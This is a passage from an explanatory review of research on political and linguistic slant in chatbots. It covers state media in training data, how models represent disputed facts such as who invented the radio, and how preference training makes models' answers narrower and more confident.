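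Chatbots that search the web can also pick up slant from the pages they retrieve. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. It concluded that people who ask in Mandarin are more likely to encounter such claims, and attributed this to the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language. When search is on, testers cannot easily tell whether a claim came from training or from a page the chatbot just retrieved.

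None of the six studies alone shows that state media changed a commercial model. Together they make state media the most likely explanation for at least part of the gap, because its text is in the kind of corpus companies use, commercial models can complete passages from it, and training an open model on it has the expected effect. How much of the gap state media explains is unknown.

### Newer models

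The original studies used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated several tests on newer ones and put the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions.

The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro because its English answers were already very favourable. Its answer to the Chinese prompt was the more favourable one only 59% of the time. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models in the same language. In that comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

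In the newer models, press freedom is strongly correlated with how often the answer in the national language was the more favourable one. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China. Statistically, differences in press freedom would account for about 79% of the variation between countries. Each country's score averages many answers, so the link would be much weaker for any single answer.

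Refusals complicate the comparison between models. In *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. The researchers left out any question that a model refused in either language. If models refuse the most sensitive questions most often, the results may not cover the topics where a state has the most influence.

The newer models also completed many more of the memorised phrases. Larger models tend to memorise more, but the researchers also changed the test. *Memorization Evidence* explains that they told the newer models to continue the text without commentary and allowed them up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. They also counted a match anywhere in the output, so a longer output had more chances to contain one. The increase is probably real, but part of it may come from these changes. Comparing state-coordinated phrases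 with ordinary ones is safer, since each model completed both kinds under the same conditions, and the models still completed the state-coordinated phrases at least as often.

### Does each language have its own political lean?

Waight and colleagues asked about governments and their leaders. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt also matters for topics such as gender, immigration and climate change. They used 11 models from nine developers, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, they asked the model for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They then trained a probe to tell the two sides apart and used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between them. They call the average position of the neutral passages the "neutral point".

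The neutral point varied more between languages than between models on all 14 topics. Language, including its combined effects with other factors, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic for 26%, and model for 12%. The pattern was similar across models. The average of ten models' results predicted the eleventh's with a mean correlation of 0.61.

However, no language leaned the same way on every topic. Language by itself accounted for only 1.0% of the total variation, while the combination of language and topic accounted for 6.4%. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close on another, or their order could reverse. The effect was largest on democracy and gender, and smallest on renewable energy.

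This is roughly what we would expect if a model learned from a different mix of writers in each language, with different sides dominating different topics. It is also hard to attribute to one company's post-training, since the models came from five countries. But all 11 models received the same translated prompts, so if the Greek word for "supporting" is slightly stronger than the English one, it could shift them all in the same way. Amayuelas and colleagues had no second translation to test this. They also found that the leanings matched cultural values no better than chance, so they could not explain why a language leaned one way on a given topic.

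Their scale could miss the kind of slant that Waight and colleagues measured. The scale places a model's neutral text between the model's own arguments for and against, written in the same language. If state media made all three kinds of passage more favourable to the government, the neutral text could still fall in the middle.

The wording of the prompt mattered far more than its language. About 88% of the variation was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language and on the same topic, but from different prompts. Changing the language can still change the side a model leans towards, but someone who asks only one question in each language may mistake an effect of wording for an effect of language.

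### How much slant survives post-training?

Graf and colleagues followed a slant from pretraining through to the assistant, which none of these studies of finished models can do. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, mixing small amounts of slanted comment text into the pretraining data. They then turned each base model into an assistant using examples without any slant. The comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, so the results concern brand preferences and not politics.

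The researchers compared the probability of a statement that favoured the promoted company with the probability of the same statement with the names swapped. Without slanted text, base models gave the version favouring the promoted company a higher probability in slightly more than half of the pairs. With the largest amount of slanted text, still a tiny part of the data, they did so in more than 70%. This held at every model size, so larger models were no more resistant during pretraining.

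Post-training removed much more of the shift in larger models. About 40% of it remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% in the two largest. This suggests that commercial models, which are far larger, might keep almost none of it.

Yet Waight and colleagues found that larger commercial models tended to show a bigger gap between Chinese and English. The two studies' results may differ because Graf and colleagues tested their models in English, which was the main language of the post-training examples, while the slant about China is strongest in Chinese, which probably gets less post-training. Another possible reason is that the Chinese state has produced millions of documents over many years on subjects where critics inside the country can publish little. Neither study tested these explanations, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters is too small to show what happens in the largest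 models.

### When volume wins

The volume of one side's text matters only relative to what others write. If 100 documents discuss a leader, half favourable and half critical, and censors remove 40 of the critical ones, the favourable share rises from 50% to 83% without the government publishing anything new. To reach the same share by publishing alone, the government's supporters would have to write 200 more favourable documents. A government that controls the press can both remove criticism and publish more favourable text.

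Unequal access to text widens this difference. State media often leave their articles free to read, as Waight and colleagues point out, while many independent newspapers depend on paying subscribers, and some are suing AI companies to keep their work out of training data. A corpus built from text that is free to copy may therefore contain more state media and less independent reporting than people in a country read.

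Official text can have the same advantage when nobody objects to it. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues asked models about the official vaccination schedules of more than 59 countries, in each country's language. The results suggest that models are more likely to reproduce a country's own schedule if most speakers of its language live there. Text in Icelandic, for example, contains few alternatives to Iceland's schedule, whereas many countries publish schedules in Spanish.

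Consistent wording also helps a source tilt a model, as with the campaign slogan in the earlier example. When hundreds of newspapers use the same phrase for a policy, that phrase can become the model's most probable continuation, even if critics write just as much but each describe the policy differently.

Wide copying helps a government's wording get past filters and hides where it came from. Most of the matching documents in CulturaX were on sites that the researchers could not identify as government or news sites, and such pages may give no sign that a government wrote part of them. The copying need not be part of a plan to influence AI. The researchers write in Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to do this, but they expect governments to try in future.

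Campaigners in an open debate rarely have all of these advantages. On abortion in the United States, both sides publish constantly and each has its own slogans, so even a very prolific group competes with a large amount of opposing text. The same group could sway a model much more on a narrow claim that its opponents have never answered.

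## Does a model know when a question is disputed?

A slant in the training text matters less if the model's answers also mention that people disagree. Whether they do depends on three abilities that are easy to confuse. A model asked who invented the radio may be uncertain, with its probability split between Guglielmo Marconi and Alexander Popov. Its activations may encode that the credit is disputed. It may also mention the dispute in its written answer.

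A model can have any one of these abilities without the others. It may be uncertain only because it lacks information. If its training text doesn't include a minor footballer's birthplace, the model will spread its probability over many towns, although nobody disputes the answer. A model that is uncertain because its training text contains conflicting answers may still not mention the disagreement. A model could also give Marconi nearly all of its probability as the inventor of radio and still represent the fact that many Russians credit Popov. And it could produce "views differ" as a stock phrase on a question that nobody disputes.

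### Uncertainty about disputed facts

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models are less certain about disputed facts than about other facts. To find disputed facts, they searched the edit histories of articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial issues for reversions, in which one editor changes a word and another changes it back. A language model then used the surrounding text to write a question with the two words as rival answers. The researchers dropped pairs of words that meant nearly the same thing, and they dropped reversions involving an anonymous editor to exclude vandalism. Annotators then checked the questions, and 694 remained. Their agreement was modest, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

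For comparison, the researchers took facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stable if nobody had edited it and as time-dependent if it had more than one edit.

They measured conflict inside a model with semantic entropy. The model answers each question ten times at a high temperature, and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The score is then

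SE ≈ −(1/V) × the sum of log p(g) over the V groups,

where p(g) is the total probability of the sampled answers in group g. A high score means that the model gives each meaning little probability.

| Model | Stable facts | Time-dependent facts | Disputable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.71 | 17.35 | 18.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.49 | 11.74 | 12.42 |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.43 | 11.09 | 10.40 |

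Llama 2 and Mistral were less certain about disputable facts than about stable ones, but Qwen2 was not. The results for time-dependent facts were also mixed, since Llama 2 was slightly more certain about them than about stable facts. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models have more internal conflict over changing and disputed facts, but these scores support that conclusion for only some models.

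Another reason for caution is that longer answers score higher, whatever they assert, because p(g) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. This is why scores of 10 to 19 are possible. A model that divided its probability evenly between two one-word answers would score only 0.69, if the logarithms are natural. Two extra tokens with a probability of 1/2 each would add 1.39, more than the gap between disputable and stable facts for Llama 2.

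The stable facts are also a poor baseline, because the models answered only 9% to 13% of these questions correctly without help. Much of their uncertainty about stable facts must therefore come from missing knowledge. A fairer test would compare disputed facts with stable facts that the model gets right.

The researchers also gave the models a passage containing a particular answer. The models adopted that answer less often for disputable facts than for stable ones, although one might expect a model split between two answers to switch easily. Llama 2 adopted it in 63.8% of cases for disputable facts and 78.4% for stable ones. The figures were 62.5% and 70.5% for Mistral, and 59.5% and 61.5% for Qwen2. Semantic entropy did not predict which answers would change. On time-dependent facts, its correlation with how far a passage shifted Llama 2's answers was 0.003.

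These are early results from small models. Pham and colleagues later used the same questions with four other models, including the newer Qwen3 4B, but did not repeat the comparison. They trained the models on altered passages that contradicted the originals, as they had done with biographies of invented people. The conflict again appeared in the last layers, but it was harder to control. They copied activations into GPT-2 XL from a version without contradictory training, at the layer that worked best for invented people. This changed the answer in about 21% of cases for invented people and 9% for real subjects. Components that specialised in one of the rival facts were also much rarer for real subjects. A model may therefore store a real dispute less neatly than experiments with invented people suggest.

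### Inconsistent answers on controversial topics

A model that is unsure may also change its answer from one question to the next. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 propose controversial topics, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks, and write several related questions on each. They then measured how much the probabilities that models gave to supporting and opposing answers varied between questions. Their measure is 0 if the probabilities are the same for every question and about 0.46 if a model switches completely between two options.

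The chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3 70B was more than twice as consistent, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. The gap may be different in newer models.

The wording of the questions could explain part of this gap. "Yes" meant support in 94% of the questions on uncontroversial American topics and 65% of those on controversial ones. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore look more consistent on uncontroversial topics, even if it had no information about what people dispute. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they reworded a single question, which shouldn't change what "yes" means.

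Base models varied less by topic. On American topics, the inconsistency of the Llama 3 base model ranged from 0.07 to 0.20, and that of its chat version from 0 to 0.45. The chat version scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, while the base model scored about 0.2 and 0.1. This suggests that post-training produces much of the pattern, but the measure also makes mild preferences look consistent. A model that moves from 60% support to 40% scores only about 0.07, while one that moves from 95% to 5% scores about 0.38, although the more probable answer changes in both cases. The base model may change its more probable answer just as often as the chat model but score lower because its probabilities are closer to even.

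In either case, a model's inconsistency is at most an effect of the dispute. The 84 people who answered the same kind of questions had an average inconsistency of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for the Llama 3 chat model. Someone can know that people disagree about euthanasia and still answer every question about it consistently. Inconsistency also doesn't always indicate doubt, since a person may think euthanasia is wrong but want it to be legal.

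Moore and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can carry information about disputes. To build their test, they had GPT-4 sort topics as controversial or uncontroversial, and human annotators rated the questions on its controversial topics as significantly more controversial than the others. So at least one assistant could tell the two kinds of topic apart when prompted to. This doesn't show whether the same information affects its answer when someone simply asks about euthanasia.

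### Looking for the dispute in the activations

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, looked inside two open models while they judged 12 health claims. Four claims were fabricated, such as that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA. Four had some basis but overstated it, such as that a ketogenic diet makes counting calories largely unnecessary. The other four were defensible but too absolute, such as that walking 10,000 steps a day has no benefit beyond that of 7,500. The models chose among seven answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the researchers measured how widely they spread their probability:

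H = −(the sum of p log₂ p over the seven answers) / log₂ 7.

The score is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all seven are equally likely.

For Qwen3.5 9B, the fabricated claims scored close to 0.36, while the absolute claims about ice baths and blue-light glasses scored 0.65 and 0.68. Llama 3.3 70B did not separate the claims in this way. It scored near zero on a fabricated claim about genetically modified food, but also on the overstated claim about diet and the absolute one about ice baths. (Qi and Lerman also describe a technical floor of about 0.35 for both models, which is hard to square with Llama's near-zero scores.)

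A model can score high even when all its probability is on one side of the question. One that divides its probability evenly between "agree" and "somewhat agree" scores 0.36, the same as one that divides it evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree".

Qi and Lerman then challenged each answer with a counter-claim. They attributed it to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, with evidence ranging from a small pilot study to a large trial. To measure how easily a model changed its answer, they divided its shift towards the counter-claim by the strength of the challenge. Across four models, the averages were 0.02 to 0.26 for fabricated claims, 0.17 to 0.41 for overstated claims and 0.14 to 0.73 for absolute claims. Every model moved least on the fabricated claims. This fits the idea that models carry some information about how open a claim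 is to dispute, but each group has only four claims, and absolute wording may itself make a model more likely to shift to a milder answer.

Internal uncertainty explained little of this movement. In Qwen, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal certainty correlated at 0.18 with the size of the shift. In Llama, the change in uncertainty during the challenge correlated at 0.19 with the size of the shift. Each accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variation.

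The results also seem to conflict with *DYNAMICQA*, where the uncontested facts were the easiest to overwrite. This is probably because those facts were mostly obscure, whereas training data contains many rebuttals of famous health myths. A model's resistance to challenges is therefore a poor indicator of whether a claim is contested, unless researchers also account for how much the model has learned about the claim.

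A more direct test would be a probe that separates contested claims from settled ones, but no study appears to have trained one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy in Llama 3 8B, but the test statements were all unambiguous. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) describes another that recovers which side a model takes on a question, not whether people dispute it.

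Labels suitable for training a probe to detect disputes exist. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) uses 3,561 Wikipedia topics, each rated by at least ten people on whether others would argue about it. It is harder to make sure that the probe detects the dispute and not something that tends to accompany it. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but only because the tasks differed in format. A probe for disputes could similarly learn to recognise words such as "abortion" or "should".

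Researchers could reduce this risk with pairs of claims on the same subject, such as "Marconi was born in Bologna" and "Marconi invented the radio". They would also need obscure but undisputed facts, to check that the probe doesn't just detect ignorance. If the probe passed both tests, they could shift the model's activations in the direction the probe had found and see whether the model's answers mentioned the dispute more often. Until someone does this, the text that models write is the best evidence that they carry such information.

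### Who invented the radio?

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. They didn't tell the models to choose a side or to be balanced, and they collected five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7. A language model sorted the 75,896 answers into three groups. Of these answers, 60.5% treated credit as open, and 34.9% named a main claimant but also mentioned a rival or noted that some people credit someone else. Only 4.6% gave one name as settled and left out the rivals.

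Those figures depend heavily on how the researchers asked. When the question was open ("Who invented X?"), 11.2% of answers presented one name as settled. When it named two claimants ("Was X invented by A or by B?"), the share was 3.1%. Only 252 of the 1,380 prompts used the open form, so the overall figure is close to the lower one. With equal numbers of each form, it would have been about 7%. Naming the rivals seems to help, but it also gives the model the information being tested. The open form is therefore the better test of whether a model mentions a dispute unprompted.

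The middle group is also hard to interpret. An answer such as "Marconi, not Popov" denies the rival's claim, yet the study's coding rules would probably count it as partial acknowledgement. Such answers are especially likely when the question names both men. The share of answers that truly acknowledge a dispute is therefore closer to 60.5% than to the 95.4% that did anything other than present one name as settled. But the 60.5% is less certain, because two coding models agreed on 79.1% of answers when they used all three groups, compared with 97.0% when they only had to separate single-name answers from the rest. No human coders checked a sample.

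The disputes differed widely. Disputes with more claimants had more questions naming two of them, so the table also shows how many questions took the open form.

| Dispute | Open-form questions | One name as settled | Main claimant and a rival | Credit treated as open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 1 in 3 | 23.6% | 35.5% | 40.9% |
| Periodic table | 1 in 3 | 9.0% | 82.3% | 8.7% |
| Calculus | 1 in 3 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
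| Liquid-fuel rocket | 1 in 7 | 16.2% | 57.9% | 25.9% |
| Telephone | 1 in 7 | 1.7% | 35.3% | 62.9% |
| Airplane | 1 in 11 | 10.0% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Radio | 1 in 15 | 0.8% | 21.4% | 77.8% |

Radio had a low rate of single-name answers partly because few of its questions were open. But insulin and calculus had the same mix of questions, so the mix can't explain why their results differ. It also can't fully explain the result for rockets, because only about 14% of those answers came from open questions. Even if all of those gave one name, some answers to questions that named two claimants must have given one name too.

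The difference between insulin and calculus may come from how people write about them. The quarrel between Newton and Leibniz is famous, so many texts about the origin of calculus probably mention both men. Texts about insulin may more often credit Frederick Banting and leave out his Romanian rival, Nicolae Paulescu. A model trained to predict the next word would reproduce this difference in its answers. Guey and colleagues had no access to the training data and tested finished assistants, so post-training may also contribute.

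Answers varied almost as much between models as between disputes. Grok 4.3 presented one name as settled in 11.5% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for GLM-5.1. GPT-4o-mini rarely did so outright (8.7%), but it treated credit as open in only 19.0% of its answers, compared with 83.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Answer length can't be the main reason for these differences, although Guey and colleagues suggest that models with shorter answers leave out rival claimants more often. Qwen3.6 Plus wrote the second-longest answers and had the second-highest rate of single-name answers, at 10.3%, while GPT-5.3 wrote some of the shortest and had a rate of 3.2%.

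### Which rivals get a mention

The language of the question affected which claimants models named. Models named Popov in 85% of answers to Russian questions about the radio and 48% of answers in the other languages. Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, appeared in 98% of answers in Chinese and 79% in other languages. For the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, the figures were 81% in Portuguese and 66% in other languages. Language hardly affected how often models named the most famous claimants. Marconi appeared in at least 98% of answers whether or not the question was in Italian.

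After adjusting for answer length and other factors, Guey and colleagues estimate that asking in a claimant's own language raised the odds that the claimant was mentioned by 80% overall and tripled them for open questions, which named nobody. As a check, they included magnetic resonance imaging, whose main claimants all count as English-speaking. Those claimants appeared only 2 to 4 points more often in English than in other languages.

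The obvious explanation is that Russian text mentions Popov more often. The researchers could test this only roughly, by using the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language as a stand-in for the amount of text about them. Taking article length into account barely reduced the effect. But Wikipedia is a small part of what people write in any language, and editors often translate its articles, so differences in the wider body of text could still explain the effect. Some claimants were not named more often in their own language. Paulescu, for example, appeared in 68% of answers in Romanian and 69% in the other languages.

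These results suggest that models often contain information that their answers leave out. A model that names Popov in Russian still has some record of his claim when asked in English, even if it retrieves that record less easily. The results also show that an answer can acknowledge a dispute without covering it fully. Models almost never presented one inventor of the radio as settled, but in languages other than Russian they left out Popov about half of the time, because they could name other rivals, such as Nikola Tesla, instead. A reader of those answers would learn that credit is disputed but not that Russia has its own candidate.

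Disputes over inventions are a fairly easy case because they are well documented, most are old, and few users will object to hearing about a rival inventor. It may be harder for a model to acknowledge a dispute that people only started writing about last month, or one that divides a company's customers.

### When the sources disagree in the prompt

So far, the models have had to rely on what they learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes between conflicts within a model's memory, conflicts between its memory and the prompt, and conflicts within the prompt. The last kind arises whenever a chatbot searches the web and finds pages that contradict one another. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) suggests that this kind may be easier to handle than a conflict in memory, because models are usually good at summarising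 different views in a prompt.

Even so, models often state contested claims flatly when they have been given sources that disagree. For each of 100 contentious questions, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models web pages that disagreed about the answer and asked for a three-paragraph report on the question's subject. A language model then split each report into individual claims and checked every claim against every page. A claim counted as conflicted if at least one page supported it and at least one contradicted it. Carefully qualified claims can avoid being counted as conflicted, because a page that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it.

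The table shows the average share of conflicted claims in the reports. Lower is better.

| Model | No guidance | Brief advice to hedge | Detailed rules for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half of the claims were conflicted, and telling the models to be balanced barely helped. A second score is the share of relevant pages that contradicted each claim. Together, the two scores imply that, on average, no more than about 30% of the relevant pages contradicted a conflicted claim. The models seem to have mostly repeated the position that more pages supported.

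These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. A sentence such as "Smith considers the method safe, but Jones disagrees" acknowledges a dispute, yet the scoring model may split it into two claims and count both as conflicted. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why detailed rules telling the models to attribute information to its source did not lower the scores further. The task also asked the models to report on a subject, such as a web design technique, rather than answer the contested question about it, so they could reasonably spend much of the report on other things.

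The results don't show that models handle conflicts in a prompt worse than conflicts in memory, because the two studies scored answers differently. The study of inventions classified whole answers, and an answer with even one sentence about a rival inventor didn't count as naming a single inventor. *ConflictScore* counts every claim, so a report with a clear paragraph on the disagreement can still score badly. A fair comparison would put the same disputes to the same models with and without documents, and score both sets of answers the same way.

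In another experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether pointing out the conflicts improves the answers. Four models used ten web pages to answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model then checked its own answer for conflicted claims, received the results and answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 84.9% correct to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when only prompted to weigh the evidence carefully. On questions where the check found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other three models gained 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

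Each model did its own checking, so it could evidently detect the contradictions, but it made little use of them until a separate step required it to compare each claim with each page. Similarly, the models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested could identify the better source when asked but did not consistently rely on it. However, every question in TruthfulQA has a correct answer. On a dispute about values, a better response would describe both sides, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether the extra step would produce such a response.

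## Does later training make chatbots surer than the dispute allows?

A chatbot may leave out a dispute that its base model would have mentioned, because post-training changes the probabilities that pretraining produced. Post-training can change the direction of a stance, as when most of the chat models that Bladon and Bent tested moved towards their developer's own country. It can also turn a slight preference into a firm one, or make a model that used to give several positions give the same one almost every time. But post-training doesn't always make stances firmer. It removed most of the planted brand preference in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained, and it made neutral answers more common in the tests by Osman and colleagues.

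### Survey answers that narrowed to one view

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an influential early study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as party, income, education and religion. Its test, OpinionQA, used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys.

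For each question, they took the probabilities a model gave to the answer options and compared them with the shares of a group that chose each option. With N options in order, such as from "very likely" to "not at all likely", the similarity is

1 − D/(N − 1),

where D is the smallest total distance that probability has to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. Suppose half of a group picks the second of four options and half picks the third. A model that splits its probability the same way scores 1. A model that always picks the second option scores 0.83, so the measure penalises false unanimity only mildly.

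The base models' answers were closest to those of lower-income people, moderates, Protestants, and Catholics. The OpenAI models trained on human feedback were closer to liberals and to people with more education and higher incomes. The answers of one of these models, text-davinci-003, were also less varied. It often put nearly all of its probability on one option, and it assigned a probability of over 99% to approval of Joe Biden's performance as president. No large group of Americans, including Democrats, was that united. The model's answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates, without the disagreement within those groups.

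These models date from 2022 or earlier. OpenAI did not build text-davinci-003 from the older base model in the study, so comparing the two is not a clean before-and-after test. Wang, Ma and colleagues later found that the probabilities a chat model assigns to answer letters can differ from the answers it writes.

More recent tests of finished chatbots have also found a narrow range of answers, though the answers do not always lean to one side. Researchers in Denmark built fictitious voters from political candidates' questionnaire answers and asked chatbots which party each should vote for. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the economic right. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first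 choice. A single left-to-right score for these recommendations could fall near the middle even though the chatbots almost never recommended several established parties.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

The arithmetic of preference training helps explain the narrowing. Raters, who may be people or other models, compare pairs of answers. The developer then fits a reward r to each answer so that the chance of a rater preferring answer i to answer j is

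1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

Training raises the average reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. In the standard version, the best possible result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), and training multiplies the odds of A against B by 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1, a common setting, this factor is about 58. The table applies this to the earlier example of a model that asserts A with probability 0.60, asserts B with probability 0.25, and says the matter is disputed with probability 0.15.

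| | A | B | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 60% of raters prefer A to either alternative | 0.989 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 60% of raters prefer "disputed" to either alternative | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.911 |

Preference training turns a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. A model does best in pretraining by reproducing the divisions in the text, but nothing in preference training rewards it for reproducing the division among the raters. This amplification can make a model one-sided or make it acknowledge the dispute almost every time, depending on which kind of answer the raters slightly prefer.

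Real training does not reach this ideal, and raters respond to an answer's length, tone and helpfulness as well as its position. If they prefer confident prose, training can make a model's answers firmer even if no one favoured either side.

### Surer of facts, and of its own answers

Newer evidence on factual questions shows that models do become too sure. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They sorted the models' predictions into ten groups by confidence and calculated

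calibration error = the sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If a model gives a set of answers a probability of 70% and 70% of them are right, those answers add nothing to the calibration error. If it gives them a probability of 95% and only 70% are right, they add 25 percentage points, weighted by their share of all answers.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, same plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
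|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, the error rose by 15.8 points between the base models and the assistants in their usual chat format, while accuracy rose by 4.8 points. Most of the increase in error came from post-training, because the error was already much higher when the researchers gave the assistants the same plain prompt as the base models. In each family, calibration worsened more in the smaller model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two earlier explanations that fit the arithmetic above. The first is that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right. The second is that optimising for preferences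 can make a model ignore alternatives that might be correct.

The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, placed either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own. The average gap was 15.8 points when the researchers used the probability of the word "true", 18.1 when they asked for a percentage, and 26.8 when the model chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". So asking a chatbot how sure it is of what it just wrote tends to inflate the confidence it reports. Llama 3.1 70B was a partial exception, with gaps of 1.5 and 2.5 points on the last two measures.

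MMLU questions have agreed answers, so these results don't directly show what happens on disputed ones. They probably apply best to open factual questions, such as what caused the Arab Spring. Calibration doesn't apply to disputes about values, so researchers can only compare the spread of a model's answers with that of some group of people, as OpinionQA does. Moore and colleagues found wider swings in the Llama 3 chat model's probabilities on euthanasia, which hints at a similar sharpening.

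### Which arguments an answer includes

An answer can be one-sided without stating a verdict if it gives only one side's arguments. In June 2026, the Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and counted how often an answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Gab's Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers, and Claude in the other 57%.

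Gab markets Arya as a conservative chatbot, so a developer's stated aims evidently don't determine how its chatbot answers. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Public opinion therefore doesn't explain their one-sided answers, and neither does settled evidence, because the dispute is about values.

Other tests of the same companies' models have had different results. Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini's replies to realistic neutral prompts were close to neutral on average. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from Grok mostly leaned right in that test, whereas those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. In the Post's test, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments more often than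 only right-leaning ones, but on transgender rights it gave only the right-leaning side. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention on that question, because the answer matched Elon Musk's public position. The way such a model seems to lean can therefore depend on which questions a tester picks.

An answer can also give both sides and still be unbalanced. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measured how much emphasis eight models gave each argument on 28 contested topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. The models answered with limits of 50 to 1,000 words or with no limit. A professional debater had condensed crowd workers' arguments into the main ones for and against on each topic, 243 in all. Another model marked whether each of 6,645 answers asserted an argument, mentioned it only to dismiss it, or left it out. It agreed with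 two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

No model covered more than 58.4% of the arguments, even with a 1,000-word limit, so every answer left some out. The researchers classed arguments on social topics as libertarian or authoritarian, and those on economic topics as left or right. The space columns below show which side's arguments received more words, and by how much. A value of +1 would mean that only libertarian or left-wing arguments received space, and −1 that only authoritarian or right-wing ones did. A model that treated every listed argument equally would score +0.04 on social topics and +0.06 on economic ones.

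| Model | Opens with a libertarian argument | Opens with a left-wing argument | Space, social topics | Space, economic topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.3% | 59.4% | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.1% | 59.8% | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 61.1% | +0.32 | +0.44 |
| Grok 4 | 58.3% | 52.3% | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.1% | 56.2% | +0.18 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 66.7% | 55.1% | +0.29 | +0.34 |
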